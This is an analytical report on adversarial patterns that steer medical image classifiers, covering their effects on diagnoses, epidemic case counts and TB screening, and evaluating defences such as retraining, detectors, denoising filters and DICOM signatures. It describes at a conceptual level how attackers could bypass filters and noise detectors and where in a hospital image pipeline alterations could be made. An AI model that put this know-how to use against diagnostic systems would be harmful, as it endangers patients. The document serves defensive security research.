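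Forced errors would therefore include many clear-cut cases. In Garbe and colleagues' registry, doctors had often mistaken melanomas on the hands and feet for warts or fungal infections. A universal pattern could also hide a typical melanoma on someone's back. A doctor who looked at the lesion would recognise it more easily than one on the hand or foot, but if nobody did, the patient would miss a diagnosis the software would normally have made.

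Repeating the scan is also less useful. After an ordinary error, the classifier may get a new image right, because the patient's position and the noise in the image have changed. With a universal pattern in place, a second scan through the same system would probably produce the same wrong answer, and the doctor might take the agreement as confirmation. A biopsy, a blood test or a scan at an unaffected hospital would avoid this problem.

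This matters particularly for women who are told to repeat a mammogram in six months. If the pattern were still in place, the repeat could also come back positive. About 10% of the mammograms in the American study were false positives, so if these errors were independent, about one woman in 100 would have two in a row. A pattern that forced positives in two successive rounds could give most women two in a row. Miglioretti's figures suggest that repeated false positives discourage attendance the most.

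Ordinary false positives also carry some information about risk. *Breast Cancer Incidence After a False-Positive Mammography Result* found that women who had one were more likely to develop breast cancer over the next 20 years, so watching them closely may do some good. An attacker would cause false positives in women regardless of their risk. If those results stayed in their records, doctors might watch them more closely for no reason.

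### Would patients still trust the hospital?

Studies of ordinary errors give only indirect evidence of how patients would react to an AI mistake or a cyberattack. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that screening errors can undermine trust, but notes a lack of direct studies on the fear that screening has missed a cancer. That fear could be widespread after an attack, because even patients with correct negative results would have reason to doubt them.

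Patients could be less or more likely to return after an attack than after an ordinary false positive. A doctor can explain an ordinary false positive as a result of caution, but an attack shows that the hospital lost control of its images, which may deter more patients from returning. Or patients might blame the attacker and come back once the hospital had fixed the problem. Any loss of trust could also differ between groups, since Asian and Hispanic women in the American study were the least likely to return after a false positive.

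## Could steered diagnoses distort case counts and public behaviour?

Steered diagnoses could distort a case count if officials counted a classifier's results directly, or used them to decide whom to test. COVID-19 counts came mainly from laboratory tests, so an attack on one hospital's X-ray classifier would probably have changed them very little. Tuberculosis screening seems more vulnerable today, because software that reads chest X-rays can affect who gets a laboratory test. People stayed at home more as reported COVID-19 cases and deaths rose, but nobody has shown that false figures from a classifier would have the same effect.

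### The claim and its four links

In the discussion section of the COVID-Net study, Hirano and colleagues argue that attackers could use targeted patterns to "adjust the number of COVID-19 cases", since the patterns can force both false positives and false negatives. This might change how seriously people took the disease and whether they kept their distance from others, which could harm both public health and the economy. Their experiment measured only the classifier's outputs, so it didn't test any of these effects.

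For the claim to hold, four things have to happen:

1. The classifier's results enter the official count, directly or through later tests.
2. The attack affects enough images to move the count.
3. People believe the new figure.
4. The public or officials act on it.

### How far would the count move?

Prevalence is the share of people who have a disease. A classifier makes mistakes, so the share it labels "ill", called the apparent prevalence, usually differs from the true prevalence π:

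apparent prevalence = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity).

The first term counts true positives and the second counts false positives. If the sensitivity and specificity are known, epidemiologists can work backwards with the Rogan–Gladen correction:

estimated prevalence = (apparent prevalence + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose that a screening programme X-rays 10,000 people, of whom 5% are ill, and that its classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It labels 450 of the 500 ill people and 475 of the 9,500 healthy people "ill". The apparent prevalence is therefore 9.25%, almost twice the true figure, and the correction recovers the truth:

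(0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0425 / 0.85 = 5%.

Now suppose an attacker adds a pattern to a fifth of the images, and the pattern succeeds on 95% of those, whether the person is ill or healthy.

| | No attack | Forcing "ill" | Forcing "healthy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive results | 925 | 2,640 | 840 |
| Apparent prevalence | 9.25% | 26.4% | 8.4% |
| Estimated prevalence after correction | 5% | 25% | 4% |
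| Healthy people labelled "ill" | 475 | 2,185 | 475 |
| Ill people missed | 50 | 45 | 135 |

Forcing "ill" nearly triples the number of positive results and raises the corrected prevalence estimate to five times the true value. Forcing "healthy" makes the classifier miss 85 more ill people, leaving them untreated, but lowers the estimate by only one percentage point.

The imbalance arises because few people test positive to begin with, which leaves few positive results to remove. If p is the positive rate without an attack, f the share of images attacked and s the success rate, then

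rise when forcing "ill" = f × (s − p),

fall when forcing "healthy" = f × (p − (1 − s)).

In the example, the rise is about 17 percentage points and the fall is less than one. The rise and fall would be equal if half of all results were positive, so hiding cases would lower the total much more in a ward where most patients had the disease.

The figure for extra missed patients holds only if the pattern works equally well on ill and healthy people. As with the skin lesions, a high success rate doesn't guarantee this, because the 100 images on which the pattern fails could be those of the 100 ill people under attack.

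The correction gives the wrong answer because it uses the sensitivity and specificity from before the attack. When the attacker forces "ill", the programme's overall sensitivity becomes 91% and its specificity 77%. With those values, the formula gives the right answer again:

(0.264 + 0.77 − 1) / (0.91 + 0.77 − 1) = 0.034 / 0.68 = 5%.

But an epidemiologist would know to use them only after discovering the attack and working out how many images it affected, or after checking the classifier against another test.

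### Few COVID-19 counts rested on scans

*Coronavirus Disease Case Definitions, Diagnostic Testing Criteria, and Surveillance in 25 Countries* (Suthar, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) examined the 25 countries with the most reported cases in October 2020, which had about 85% of the world's total. All 25 used diagnostic tests to confirm cases, although six also accepted a loss of taste or smell. Eighteen specified PCR, a laboratory test for the virus's genetic material. Only Brazil's definition of a confirmed case mentioned imaging.

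Imaging mattered more for "probable" cases, which lack a confirming test. Of the 16 countries that defined such cases, ten used imaging as a criterion, usually with symptoms and contact with an infected person. A forced "COVID-19" result could have added to the total in countries that published probable cases along with confirmed ones. Elsewhere it would mostly have led to a swab test, and a negative swab would have kept the patient out of the count.

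An attack that made the classifier label a chest X-ray "normal" might have stopped a doctor from ordering a swab test. But anyone ill enough to need a chest X-ray would normally have had symptoms, and all 25 countries allowed testing for people with symptoms, though many places were short of tests.

The clearest exception was in Hubei, the Chinese province where the pandemic began. In February 2020, its laboratories couldn't keep up, so officials let doctors report patients as cases if a chest scan showed pneumonia. On 13 February, China reported 13,332 of these cases at once, according to CIDRAP's *China reports gush of retrospective COVID-19 cases*. They made up about 90% of the cases reported from Hubei that day. *Disease burden and clinical severity of the first pandemic wave of COVID-19* reports that this case definition applied for only one week and only in Hubei. Even so, these cases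 were about 42% of all those reported by 24 February in Wuhan, the provincial capital, according to figures in *The comparison of epidemiological characteristics between confirmed and clinically diagnosed cases*.

Hubei shows that diagnoses made from scans can dominate an official count when laboratories are overwhelmed. Doctors made those diagnoses, as far as these accounts show, but a health service under similar pressure might now rely on a classifier. The episode also shows that health officials may question a sudden jump. WHO (2020) left the new cases out of its total that day and asked China when they had occurred. The head of its emergencies programme, Mike Ryan, told reporters that the jump did not reflect a surge in infections.

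Ordinary changes to a case definition can also distort counts far more than an attack on one hospital could. China used seven versions of its COVID-19 case definition between January and early March 2020. Suthar and colleagues cite an estimate that if the fifth version had applied from the start, China would have confirmed 232,000 cases by 20 February instead of 55,508.

False positives from one hospital could distort the case count more when real cases are rare. Watanabe and Yabu (2021) report in *Japan's voluntary lockdown* that daily new infections in Tokyo fell from a peak of 209 in spring 2020 to two on 23 May. If a positive X-ray alone had counted as a case, a hospital producing 50 false positives a day would have raised the peak by about a quarter and the 23 May count from two to 52. Japan lifted its state of emergency two days later, so the count was easiest to distort just as the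 government was deciding whether to end the restrictions.

### Did people respond to the figures?

The last link has the best evidence, though the studies had to separate people's own caution from the effect of government orders. *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2020) used mobile phone data to count visits to 2.25 million American businesses, and compared those in the same commuting area but on different sides of a border. In the Quad Cities, for example, the Illinois towns of Moline and Rock Island were under a stay-at-home order, while Davenport and Bettendorf in Iowa were not.

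Visits fell by about 60 percentage points between early March and mid-April 2020, and the orders explained only about 7 points of that. Customers also moved from busy shops to quieter ones in the same industry, which suggests they feared infection. Visits fell further in counties with more COVID-19 deaths. If the local relationship held for the whole country, the rise in deaths would account for about half the total fall.

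Goolsbee and Syverson repeated the analysis for the summer of 2020 and the following winter. Stay-at-home orders again changed visits by only about 8% to 9%, and local deaths still reduced visits.

This is good evidence that people reacted to the disease as well as to orders, but weaker evidence that they would react to a false case count. Goolsbee and Syverson measured the response to deaths, which a classifier's false diagnoses can't create. People in a county with many deaths may also know someone who is ill or hear that the hospital is full, and a false count would cause neither. Comparing the two sides of a border isolates the effect of the orders but not that of the published figures.

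Data from Japan give a more direct estimate, because the country's state of emergency had no legal force. Watanabe and Yabu measured outings with location data from about 78 million phones. The emergency began in Tokyo on 7 April 2020 and in nearby Tochigi on 16 April. Between those dates, people in both places heard the same news, but the government had asked only Tokyo's residents to stay at home. Using differences like this, they estimated that the declaration itself reduced outings by 8.5%. In Tokyo, government requests accounted for about a quarter of the total fall, and information for the rest.

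"Information" here covers government announcements as well as daily case numbers. Local case numbers alone had a small effect. A 1% rise in a prefecture's new infections reduced outings there by 0.027%. If that relationship holds for large changes, doubling the reported number would reduce outings by about 2%, and a tenfold rise would reduce them by about 6%.

By this estimate, if a prefecture's whole count nearly tripled, as the count does in the worked example when the attacker forces "ill", outings would fall by about 3%. If the count fell by 9%, as it does when the attacker forces "healthy", outings would rise by about 0.3%. These estimates leave out any response to national figures, and a false surge could have a larger effect if it led the government to declare an emergency.

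Chernozhukov, Kasahara and Schrimpf (2020), in *Causal Impact of Masks, Policies, Behavior on Early Covid-19 Pandemic*, gave government policy a larger role, attributing to it more than half of the fall in people's movements in data from American states between March and June 2020. But the estimate depends heavily on what information they assume people had. When they allowed for each state's case numbers, policies explained about 75% of the fall in visits to public transport stations. When they added national case numbers, the share dropped to about 35%. About 80% of states closed their schools within a day or two of 15 March, so the researchers couldn't easily separate the effect of the closures from that of national news.

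In the analysis that included national figures, people moved around less when national cases were high, while the number of cases in their own state had no clear effect. If that is right, an attacker would have to change the national count, which is much harder than changing a local one. But Chernozhukov and colleagues warn that the national figures may also reflect other nationwide changes at the same time. The Japanese study did find a response to local figures, so the evidence is mixed.

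The response may also fade. Fukui studied movement in Japan over a longer period and found that people feared an unknown virus in the first wave but grew used to hearing similar news. If the response does fade, a false rise in cases would have its greatest effect early in an epidemic.

### Officials who watch the trend

Officials may react to smaller changes than the public does. As Chernozhukov and colleagues note, American guidelines in 2020 recommended that states reopen only after documented cases had trended downward for 14 days. This rule depends on the direction of the count, so even a small distortion could matter.

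An attacker could make a level epidemic seem to be shrinking by forcing "healthy" on a growing share of images. If that share reached a fifth after two weeks while real cases stayed level, reported cases would drift down by about 9%, using the figures from the worked example. The false trend would stop once the share stopped growing. An attack that forced "ill" could delay reopening in the same way. It would change the case count much more, but would also be more likely to make someone check the classifier.

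False case counts could affect the epidemic itself. Chernozhukov and colleagues found that when a state had twice as many reported cases, its weekly growth rate two weeks later tended to be about 7 percentage points lower, after allowing for policies and for people's movements as tracked by phone data. They suggest that people were also taking precautions that phone data don't show, such as washing their hands more often. If so, a false surge might slow the spread of the disease while driving customers away from businesses, and a false decline might speed up the spread. The study is observational, however, and Chernozhukov and colleagues urge great caution in interpreting it.

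### Hidden cases can spread the disease directly

False negatives can make an epidemic worse even if they don't change public opinion. In September and October 2021, one English laboratory wrongly reported positive COVID-19 tests as negative. Hounsome, Herr and colleagues (2024), in *Epidemiological impact of a large number of false negative SARS-CoV-2 test results*, put the number of false negatives at about 39,000 over almost six weeks. By comparing the most affected areas with similar areas elsewhere, they estimated that the errors led to about 55,000 additional infections, or around 1.5 for each false negative.

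This was a laboratory accident rather than an attack on images, but it is the closest real example of one source producing many false negatives. The most likely explanation for most of the extra infections is that people who wrongly believed they were uninfected kept meeting others. The study can't separate this from any effect of the lower published case count.

The errors also raised the count later. Hounsome and colleagues estimate that the most affected areas had about 24,000 additional reportable cases (range 6,000 to 34,000). An attacker who hid cases to make an epidemic look smaller might therefore enlarge it enough to raise reported cases within weeks.

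If each missed patient infects 1.5 other people, the 85 extra missed patients in the worked example would lead to about 130 more infections. This estimate may be too high for a hospital, where a patient with symptoms would probably have a swab test as well as an X-ray. It could be too low for a disease with no quick second test.

### Tuberculosis screening is more exposed

Tuberculosis (TB) programmes use chest X-rays on a large scale. India has carried out more than 110 million X-ray screenings since December 2024, according to NDTV's *India's Tuberculosis Deaths Fall 38% Since 2015; 15 Lakh Asymptomatic Cases Detected* (2026), along with more than 30 million molecular tests, which detect the bacterium's genetic material. India's screening campaign found 4.86 million new cases, about 1.5 million of them in people without symptoms. Some of the X-rays come from portable machines with AI software,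 though it is unclear how many.

In a programme of this kind, a suspicious X-ray normally leads to a molecular test, and only a positive test confirms the disease. This second test reverses the result of the worked example. If everyone with a suspicious X-ray had a perfectly accurate molecular test, the programme would confirm 450 cases without an attack. Forcing "ill" on a fifth of the images would raise that only to 455, because the healthy people flagged would test negative. Forcing "healthy" on a fifth would lower it to 365, a fall of 19%, because people whose X-rays were classified as healthy would not get the molecular test.

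If a second test confirms every "ill" result, the attack that distorts the case count is the dangerous one, which makes the classifier miss real cases. People without symptoms are most at risk, since they have no other reason to see a doctor. Forcing "ill" results would instead raise the number of people who need a second test from 925 to 2,640, and a programme short of tests might then take longer to find the real cases.

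Not everyone gets the second test. In 2024, about 60% of people in India with suspected TB had a molecular test, according to Hindustan Times' *Global TB Report 2026* (2026). Worldwide, 59% of people newly diagnosed in 2025 had one of the rapid tests that the WHO recommends, according to Nigerian Tribune's *10.6 million people develop TB, 1.1 million die globally in 2025* (2026). Some of the others will have had older laboratory tests, but doctors also diagnose TB from symptoms and X-rays, and in those cases a forced positive could enter the official figures.

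Altering images from one hospital or one portable machine would make little difference to a national total in the millions. An attacker would need to alter images from many machines to shift it, perhaps through a server the machines share. A local total would be easier to change and may matter to local officials. NDTV reports that 67,933 Indian village councils gained "TB-free" status in 2025. If a low case count helps a council qualify, someone there could benefit from missed cases, although there is no sign that anyone has tampered with X-rays for this purpose.

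TB figures probably influence budgets and screening plans more than everyday behaviour such as shopping. The same is true of retinal screening figures, since diabetic eye disease isn't contagious and a false rise would give people no reason to avoid each other. Systems such as IDx-DR can report a retinal result without a specialist, so forced errors could enter the statistics unchecked if a health authority counted those results directly. It is unclear whether any country does this in its published figures. If one did, the errors would probably lead to too many or too few appointments at eye clinics.

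## Can the classifier be made resistant?

Developers can make a classifier harder to steer, but no defence tested so far has made one fully resistant. Retraining on perturbed images stopped some targeted patterns almost completely, although the medical tests covered only patterns that force a disease diagnosis, not patterns that hide one. Detectors and cleaning filters have also worked well in experiments, mostly against attackers who didn't know about them.

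### Training on perturbed images

Adversarial retraining shows the classifier perturbed images with their correct labels, so that it learns to ignore the perturbation. Hirano and colleagues tried it on the small version of COVID-Net, and Hirano and colleagues' 2021 study repeated it on the three Inception V3 classifiers. Each round had four steps:

1. Compute ten patterns against the current classifier, using its training images.
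2. Leave half the training images clean, and add one of the ten patterns, picked at random, to each of the others.
3. Train the classifier for five more passes through this mixed set.
4. Compute a fresh pattern against the retrained classifier and measure its success on the test images.

The researchers ran five rounds. In step 4, the attacker gets the new weights instead of reusing an old pattern, which makes the test fairer than many.

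The table shows targeted success rates, or fooling rates for non-targeted patterns, in per cent. The last column shows the rate for a random pattern of the same size before retraining.

| Classifier | Pattern (size) | Before | After five rounds | Random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | Melanoma (2%) | about 95 | about 30 | 12.2 |
| Retina | Neovascularisation (6%) | about 95 | about 25 | 24.8 |
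| Chest | Pneumonia (2%) | about 95 | about 50 | 47.2 |
| COVID-Net | COVID-19 (1%) | 84.0 | 16.5 | 12.6 |
| Skin | Non-targeted (4%) | 92.2 | 82.1 | 14.1 |
| Retina | Non-targeted (6%) | 70.2 | 13.1 | 1.0 |
| Chest | Non-targeted (4%) | 81.7 | 46.7 | 2.4 |
| COVID-Net | Non-targeted (2%) | 87.4 | 22.1 | 13.4 |

Retraining reduced the targeted success rate to the baseline on retinal scans and chest X-rays, but it protected the skin classifier less well. The fresh pattern still caused that classifier to label about 600 of the 2,016 ordinary moles in the test set (30%) as melanoma.

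The retrained COVID-Net still labelled 15 of the 100 pneumonia images "COVID-19", and retraining may have made it worse at detecting real COVID-19 cases. A success rate of 16.5% means that 38 of the 231 test images received that label. If 15 of them showed ordinary pneumonia, at most 23 of the 31 real COVID-19 cases received it. The classifier therefore missed at least a quarter of the COVID-19 cases, even with a pattern pushing it towards that diagnosis. Accuracy on clean images stayed at about 90%, but the test set contains so few COVID-19 images that such a loss would barely change overall accuracy.

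Retraining seems to protect less against non-targeted patterns, but the comparison is uneven because the non-targeted patterns for skin, chest and COVID-Net were twice as large as the targeted ones. On retinal scans, where both types were the same size (6%), retraining cut the fooling rate to 13.1%, although the classifier still mistook about 40% of normal retinas for diabetic swelling.

The remaining non-targeted errors can also steer diagnoses. After the fifth round, the new pattern for skin lesions made the classifier label most images "melanoma". The one for chest X-rays made it label most images "normal", so the fall in the fooling rate from 81.7% to 46.7% is less reassuring than it looks. The attacker can't choose the dominant class, which changed from round to round on the skin images, but anyone with the model's weights can check what a pattern does before using it.

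All four targeted tests used patterns aimed at an illness. The biggest gap in this evidence is that neither study reports whether retraining stops a pattern aimed at "normal" or "naevus", which would make the classifier miss disease, the error most dangerous to patients. The targeted COVID-Net test also used only 1% patterns, although 2% patterns had given the attacker nearly total control. The fresh patterns used for testing came from the same procedure as the training patterns, so an attacker with a stronger method might have succeeded more often.

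Newer work on medical images is encouraging, but it tested different attacks. Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, studied software that looks for faint objects in CT scans of a plastic test block. They computed new attacks throughout training instead of preparing them in batches. The success rate of their strongest attack on the software's confidence scores fell from about 50% to 7%, or to 13% when the training also covered the object's location, with no loss of performance. These attacks were image-specific and non-targeted. The plastic block also varies far less than patients do.

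### Defences built for universal patterns

*Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* describes a defence that needs no examples of attack patterns. Targeted universal patterns lower the entropy, or uncertainty, inside the network. The defender alters clean images step by step until they also produce low entropy, then trains the network to label them correctly. To do so, the network must learn to rely on many features of an image instead of a few dominant ones. The defender doesn't have to guess which class an attacker will choose, and needs at most 5% of the training images.

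On seven networks, the repair cut the average targeted success rate from 79.4% to 2.8%. It lowered accuracy on clean images by about 2 percentage points and took 19 minutes on average. This success rate excludes images that already belong to the target class, so almost none of it comes from images the classifier would have assigned to that class without the perturbation.

But those patterns were computed before the repair. When the researchers computed new ones against six of the repaired networks, the average success rate was 23.6% and the highest was 40.9%. They call this very low, and it is a large improvement on the 81.3% that the same attack achieved before the repair. Still, a pattern that gave four in ten patients the attacker's chosen diagnosis would be a serious problem for a hospital.

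The researchers also tested an attacker who designs patterns that keep the entropy from dropping. These patterns succeeded less than 1% of the time on a repaired ResNet-50, but the attacker seems to have computed them on the original network. A harder test would give the attacker both the repaired weights and knowledge of the method.

The paper compares several defences on everyday and satellite images:

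| Defence | Targeted success rate afterwards | Change in clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic Training | 2.8% | −2 |
| Retraining on ten known patterns | 22.3% | 0 |
| Retraining on image-specific targeted attacks | 16.7% | −10.4 |
| TRADES, which trades some accuracy for robustness | 2.2% | −11.0 |
| Extra layers that repair vulnerable features | 1.1% | −2.2 |
| A layer that limits unusually strong features | 55.9% | −7.3 |
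| DensePure, which repeatedly denoises each image and takes a vote | 1.0% | −12.1 |

Retraining on known patterns, the method closest to what Hirano and colleagues did, performed much worse than Democratic Training even though the defender knew the attacker's target. However, the comparison used only one batch of patterns for retraining instead of five. The extra repair layers did about as well as Democratic Training, but a developer has to change the network's design and compute 25 patterns before training the layers.

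None of the five datasets was medical; they contained everyday objects, sign-language letters and satellite photographs. The satellite network, with ten classes, was among the closest to a medical classifier in number of classes. It was also one of the hardest to protect, and fresh patterns succeeded on 36.9% of its images. Nobody appears to have published a test of Democratic Training on medical images. A test on the skin classifier, where ordinary retraining struggled, would need few images and little time.

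### Can added noise expose an attack?

A developer can also leave the classifier unchanged and try to detect altered images before anyone acts on the result. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) does this with random noise. The program classifies an image, then adds faint noise and classifies it again. It repeats the second step eight times and takes the median score. A clean image's score should hardly change, while an attacked image's score should shift back towards its original class. The program flags the image if the score changes by more than twice the standard deviation seen in clean images.

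A detection program tested with three networks on chest X-rays, retinal photographs and brain scans, against four kinds of attack, caught an average of 94.8% of attacked images and raised false alarms on 3.0% of clean ones. The worst result was 81.7%, for a one-step attack on retinal photographs. Each task had only two classes, so every successful attack forced a predictable diagnosis, but all the attacks were image-specific rather than universal.

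The experiment favoured the detector in two ways. First, the researchers discarded failed attacks. When they counted every chest X-ray in one test, including failures and images the network had already misclassified, detection fell to 86.1%. This drop matters less than it seems to, because missing a failed attack does little harm. Second, and more importantly, each attack stopped as soon as the diagnosis flipped, whereas a real attacker could keep going. Stopping there left the image just across the decision boundary, where a little noise could easily push it back.

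Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska conclude that nobody could tailor an attack to their method, because noise destroys the faint perturbation. They didn't test this, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Noise is added on top of the pattern and leaves it in place. In the linear classifier described earlier, noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 would typically move the score by about 0.018, compared with 3.6 for the pattern. The attack would survive, and the detector couldn't tell attacked images from clean ones. The detector works because deep networks aren't linear, but universal patterns may resemble the linear case more than image-specific ones do. A universal pattern already works on thousands of different X-rays, so faint noise may have little effect on it.

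An attacker can also prepare for the noise, usually by averaging the gradient over many random versions of the defence (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, *Keep It Real*, 2025). The resulting perturbation works despite the noise.

*Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* (Joel, Avesta and colleagues, 2023) tested five kinds of detector that learn from examples of clean and attacked CT scans, mammograms and brain scans. Against one strong attack that changed pixels by about one brightness step, the best detector correctly sorted 100% of the CT scans and mammograms and 90% of the brain scans as clean or attacked. Smaller changes were harder to detect, but they also did less damage to the classifier.

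The detectors depended on training with similar attacks. A detector trained on larger changes was worse at spotting small ones, and training on very small changes failed because there was too little to learn from. The best detectors were also neural networks, which an attacker could try to fool along with the classifier. Joel and colleagues gave the attacker access to the classifier but did not test attacks on the detectors.

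In the same study, detection was more accurate than adversarial training on a mixture of clean and attacked images for mammograms (76.4% against 66.6%), but less accurate for brain scans (74.1% against 87.9%). Using both was best only for CT scans. Detection also sets suspicious images aside without diagnosing them, so someone still has to read those scans.

### Most alarms would be false

The amount of extra reading this creates depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a hospital runs the noise detector on 100,000 images and an attacker has altered one in 1,000 of them.

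| | Images | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 100 | 95 |
| Clean | 99,900 | 2,997 |

The share of alarms that are real is

95 / (95 + 2,997) ≈ 3%.

Staff would check about 32 clean images for every attacked one. They might soon dismiss the alarms, as people tend to do when warnings are nearly always wrong. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 3.0% to about 0.1%. Catching every attack wouldn't help much, because nearly all the alarms would still come from clean images.

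The result is very different when an attacker adds the pattern to many images at once. If a fifth of the images were altered and the detector worked as well as it did in the experiment, the alarm rate would rise from 3% to about 21%. Staff could notice that rise without trusting any single alarm, which is one argument for monitoring the alarm rate across all images.

### Cleaning the image first

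A cleaning filter processes every image before classification to try to remove any perturbation. This avoids the problem of alarms, but a filter that works well with one classifier can severely degrade another's performance.

Kansal, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against adversarial attacks on Covid-19 classifier*, trained a denoiser for chest X-rays. They trained it to restore the scores that their VGG-19 classifier gave to the clean image, because the perturbation is so faint that comparing the denoiser's output with the clean image pixel by pixel gave it almost nothing to learn from. Image-specific attacks had cut the classifier's accuracy from 91% to 8%, and the denoiser raised it to 82%.

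Attacks computed on VGG-19 reduced COVID-Net's accuracy from 87% to 64%, and putting the same denoiser in front of COVID-Net reduced it further, to 33%. With the denoiser, COVID-Net recognised practically none of the COVID-19 or pneumonia images, which is the result an attacker would want from a pattern aimed at "normal". A hospital that bought a filter separately from its classifier would need to test the two together.

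Compression is a simpler filter, and early research suggested that ordinary JPEG removed many perturbations. Räber and colleagues tested JPEG and newer methods, in which a neural network compresses and rebuilds the image, on ImageNet photographs. Their attackers knew about the compression and could change each colour value by up to 4 or 8 brightness steps. The table shows how often a ResNet-50 network still gave the right answer.

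| Filter | Up to 4 steps | Up to 8 steps |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 5.2% | 0.2% |
| MRIC, a learned method, with its less realistic setting | 26.7% | 12.2% |
| MRIC with its more realistic setting | 39.0% | 21.1% |

The more realistic setting fills in plausible detail where compression has removed the original, such as the texture of leaves. This made attacks harder, though most still succeeded. Invented detail is also dangerous in medicine, because a filter that fills in plausible lung tissue might erase a small tumour or add something that looks like one. Hirano and colleagues note that rebuilding medical images with neural networks can introduce artefacts that cause misclassification even without an attack.

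### Why the attacker must know the defence

The failure of JPEG compression illustrates a common mistake in testing defences. Standard attacks need a gradient, and JPEG's rounding leaves no useful gradient to follow. These attacks then fail and the classifier appears robust, although a small change to the image could still cause a misclassification.

An attacker who knows about the filter can work around the missing gradient. One way is to run the real filter when classifying the image but treat it as if it changed nothing when computing the gradient. Another is to train a smooth imitation of the filter and use the imitation's gradient. Räber and colleagues tried both. They point out that defences tested without such tailored attacks have often turned out much weaker than first reported, and that this was true of some of their own group's earlier results.

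An attacker who transfers a pattern from another model may know nothing about the filter. But a defence has to last for years in a product that outsiders can buy and study, and they have good reason to make that effort, because a universal pattern that defeats the defence once can be reused across images.

*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, August 2026) suggests that resistance to one kind of attack may not carry over fully to another. Its attack uses an image generator, guided by a text prompt, to redraw each X-ray slightly. The attack adjusts the numbers that represent one word in the prompt until the classifier makes a mistake. The changes look like natural variation between X-rays rather than added noise.

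AUROC measures the classifier's performance as the probability that it gives a higher score to an image with a disease than to one without. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The classifier scored 0.80 on clean images and 0.44 under the new attack. Smoothing the image and JPEG compression each raised this to 0.46, and adversarial training raised it to 0.54. Against three conventional attacks, adversarial training reached only 0.58 to 0.60. Against each of the four attacks, the best defence recovered between a fifth and a third of the lost performance.

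These attacks were not universal patterns, and the redrawn images may exaggerate the problem. In the multi-disease test, a clinician read 73.8% of the images the same way after redrawing. In the rest, the redrawing had changed something the clinician could see, so some of the classifier's new answers may have been reasonable. But the defences also fell well short against conventional attacks, to which this objection doesn't apply.

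### Accuracy and computing time

Retraining takes a lot of computation. The 2021 study used five rounds of ten patterns, and each pattern needed up to 15 passes through the training images. That makes up to 750 passes, compared with 50 for the last stage of the classifier's original training. A developer has to do this once per version of the classifier. Detection by noise takes less computation to set up, but it requires nine classifications per image instead of one for as long as the hospital uses it.

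Lost accuracy is usually the more serious cost, because a less accurate classifier makes extra mistakes every day, whether or not anyone attacks it. Let c be the accuracy lost on clean images, f the share of images attacked over the classifier's working life, and s₀ and s₁ the attack's success rates before and after the defence. If all errors are equally bad, the defence prevents more errors than it causes when, roughly,

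f × (s₀ − s₁) > c.

Democratic Training cut the success rate of fresh patterns from 81.3% to 23.6% and lowered accuracy by about 2 points, so it would prevent more errors than it caused only if an attacker altered more than about 3.5% of all images. For a method that lowers accuracy by 11 points, such as TRADES, the threshold is about 14%. If the attacker altered only one image in 1,000, Democratic Training would cause about 20 errors per 1,000 images and prevent less than one.

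These accuracy losses occurred on everyday and satellite images. Hirano and colleagues found no loss of overall accuracy on medical images, which would make retraining worthwhile even if attacks are rare. The COVID-Net figures are a reason to check accuracy for each disease separately, since a classifier can keep its overall accuracy while missing more of the rarest cases.

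## What can hospitals do, and what does the law require?

Hospitals can block or detect most alterations to an image without knowing anything about the classifier or the pattern. The tools have existed for more than 20 years, but in 2020 very few scanners supported them. American and European law makes manufacturers responsible for the security of their devices, though no regulator appears to require tests against universal patterns.

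### Checking the file instead of the picture

Scanners, archives and viewing stations exchange images using the DICOM standard, which supports encrypted transfer with TLS, the method that protects web pages. Someone who intercepts an encrypted image can't read it, and the receiving computer will reject it if it has been changed. TLS protects images only while they are being sent, so it doesn't stop an intruder who is already inside the archive from changing them.

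A digital signature stays with the image. It works in three steps:

1. The scanner runs the pixel values through a hash function, which turns them into a short fingerprint.
2. It encrypts the fingerprint with a private key and stores the result in the image file.
3. A computer that later receives the file calculates the fingerprint again, decrypts the stored one with the matching public key, and compares the two.

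The fingerprints won't match if even one pixel has changed by one brightness step, so a faint pattern is as easy to detect as a pasted tumour. The attacker can't produce a valid new signature without the scanner's key. DICOM (2024) specifies this signature as a check that lasts for the life of the image, but leaves it optional. A second type, in DICOM (2026), lets the technician or doctor who approves an image sign it, so that anyone can later confirm the pixels haven't changed since that person saw them.

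An attacker may be able to get around a signature by deleting it. Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer (2020), in *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging*, point out that this works wherever signed and unsigned images are both in use. To prevent this, the classifier's software would have to refuse every image without a valid signature. It would also have to check the signature before resizing or brightening the image, because those changes invalidate the signature. Signatures normally expire after a few years, and signing a large archive again isn't practical.

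Watermarks are harder to remove because they hide the identifying information in the pixels as faint "snow". But they degrade the image, and nobody has standardised them. A watermark is also a faint pattern added to the image, like an adversarial perturbation, and Eichelberg and colleagues worry that a neural network might learn to react to it instead of the disease.

A simpler check is to save a copy of each image, or just its fingerprint, when it reaches the archive, and later compare it with what the classifier received. The copy or fingerprint has to be kept where an intruder in the archive can't change it, such as in an offline backup. A fingerprint is enough to reveal a change, but investigators would need the whole image to recover the pattern.

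The table shows which of these measures would work at each point where someone might add a pattern.

| Where the pattern is added | Encrypted transfer | Signature made at the scanner | Comparison with a saved copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the image is signed, for example by a clinic that takes its own photographs | No help | No help | No help |
| Between scanner and archive | Blocks it | Reveals it | No help, since the copy has the pattern too |
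| Inside the archive | No help | Reveals it | Reveals it |
| Between archive and classifier | Blocks it | Reveals it | Reveals it |
| Inside the classifier's software, after the checks | No help | No help | No help |

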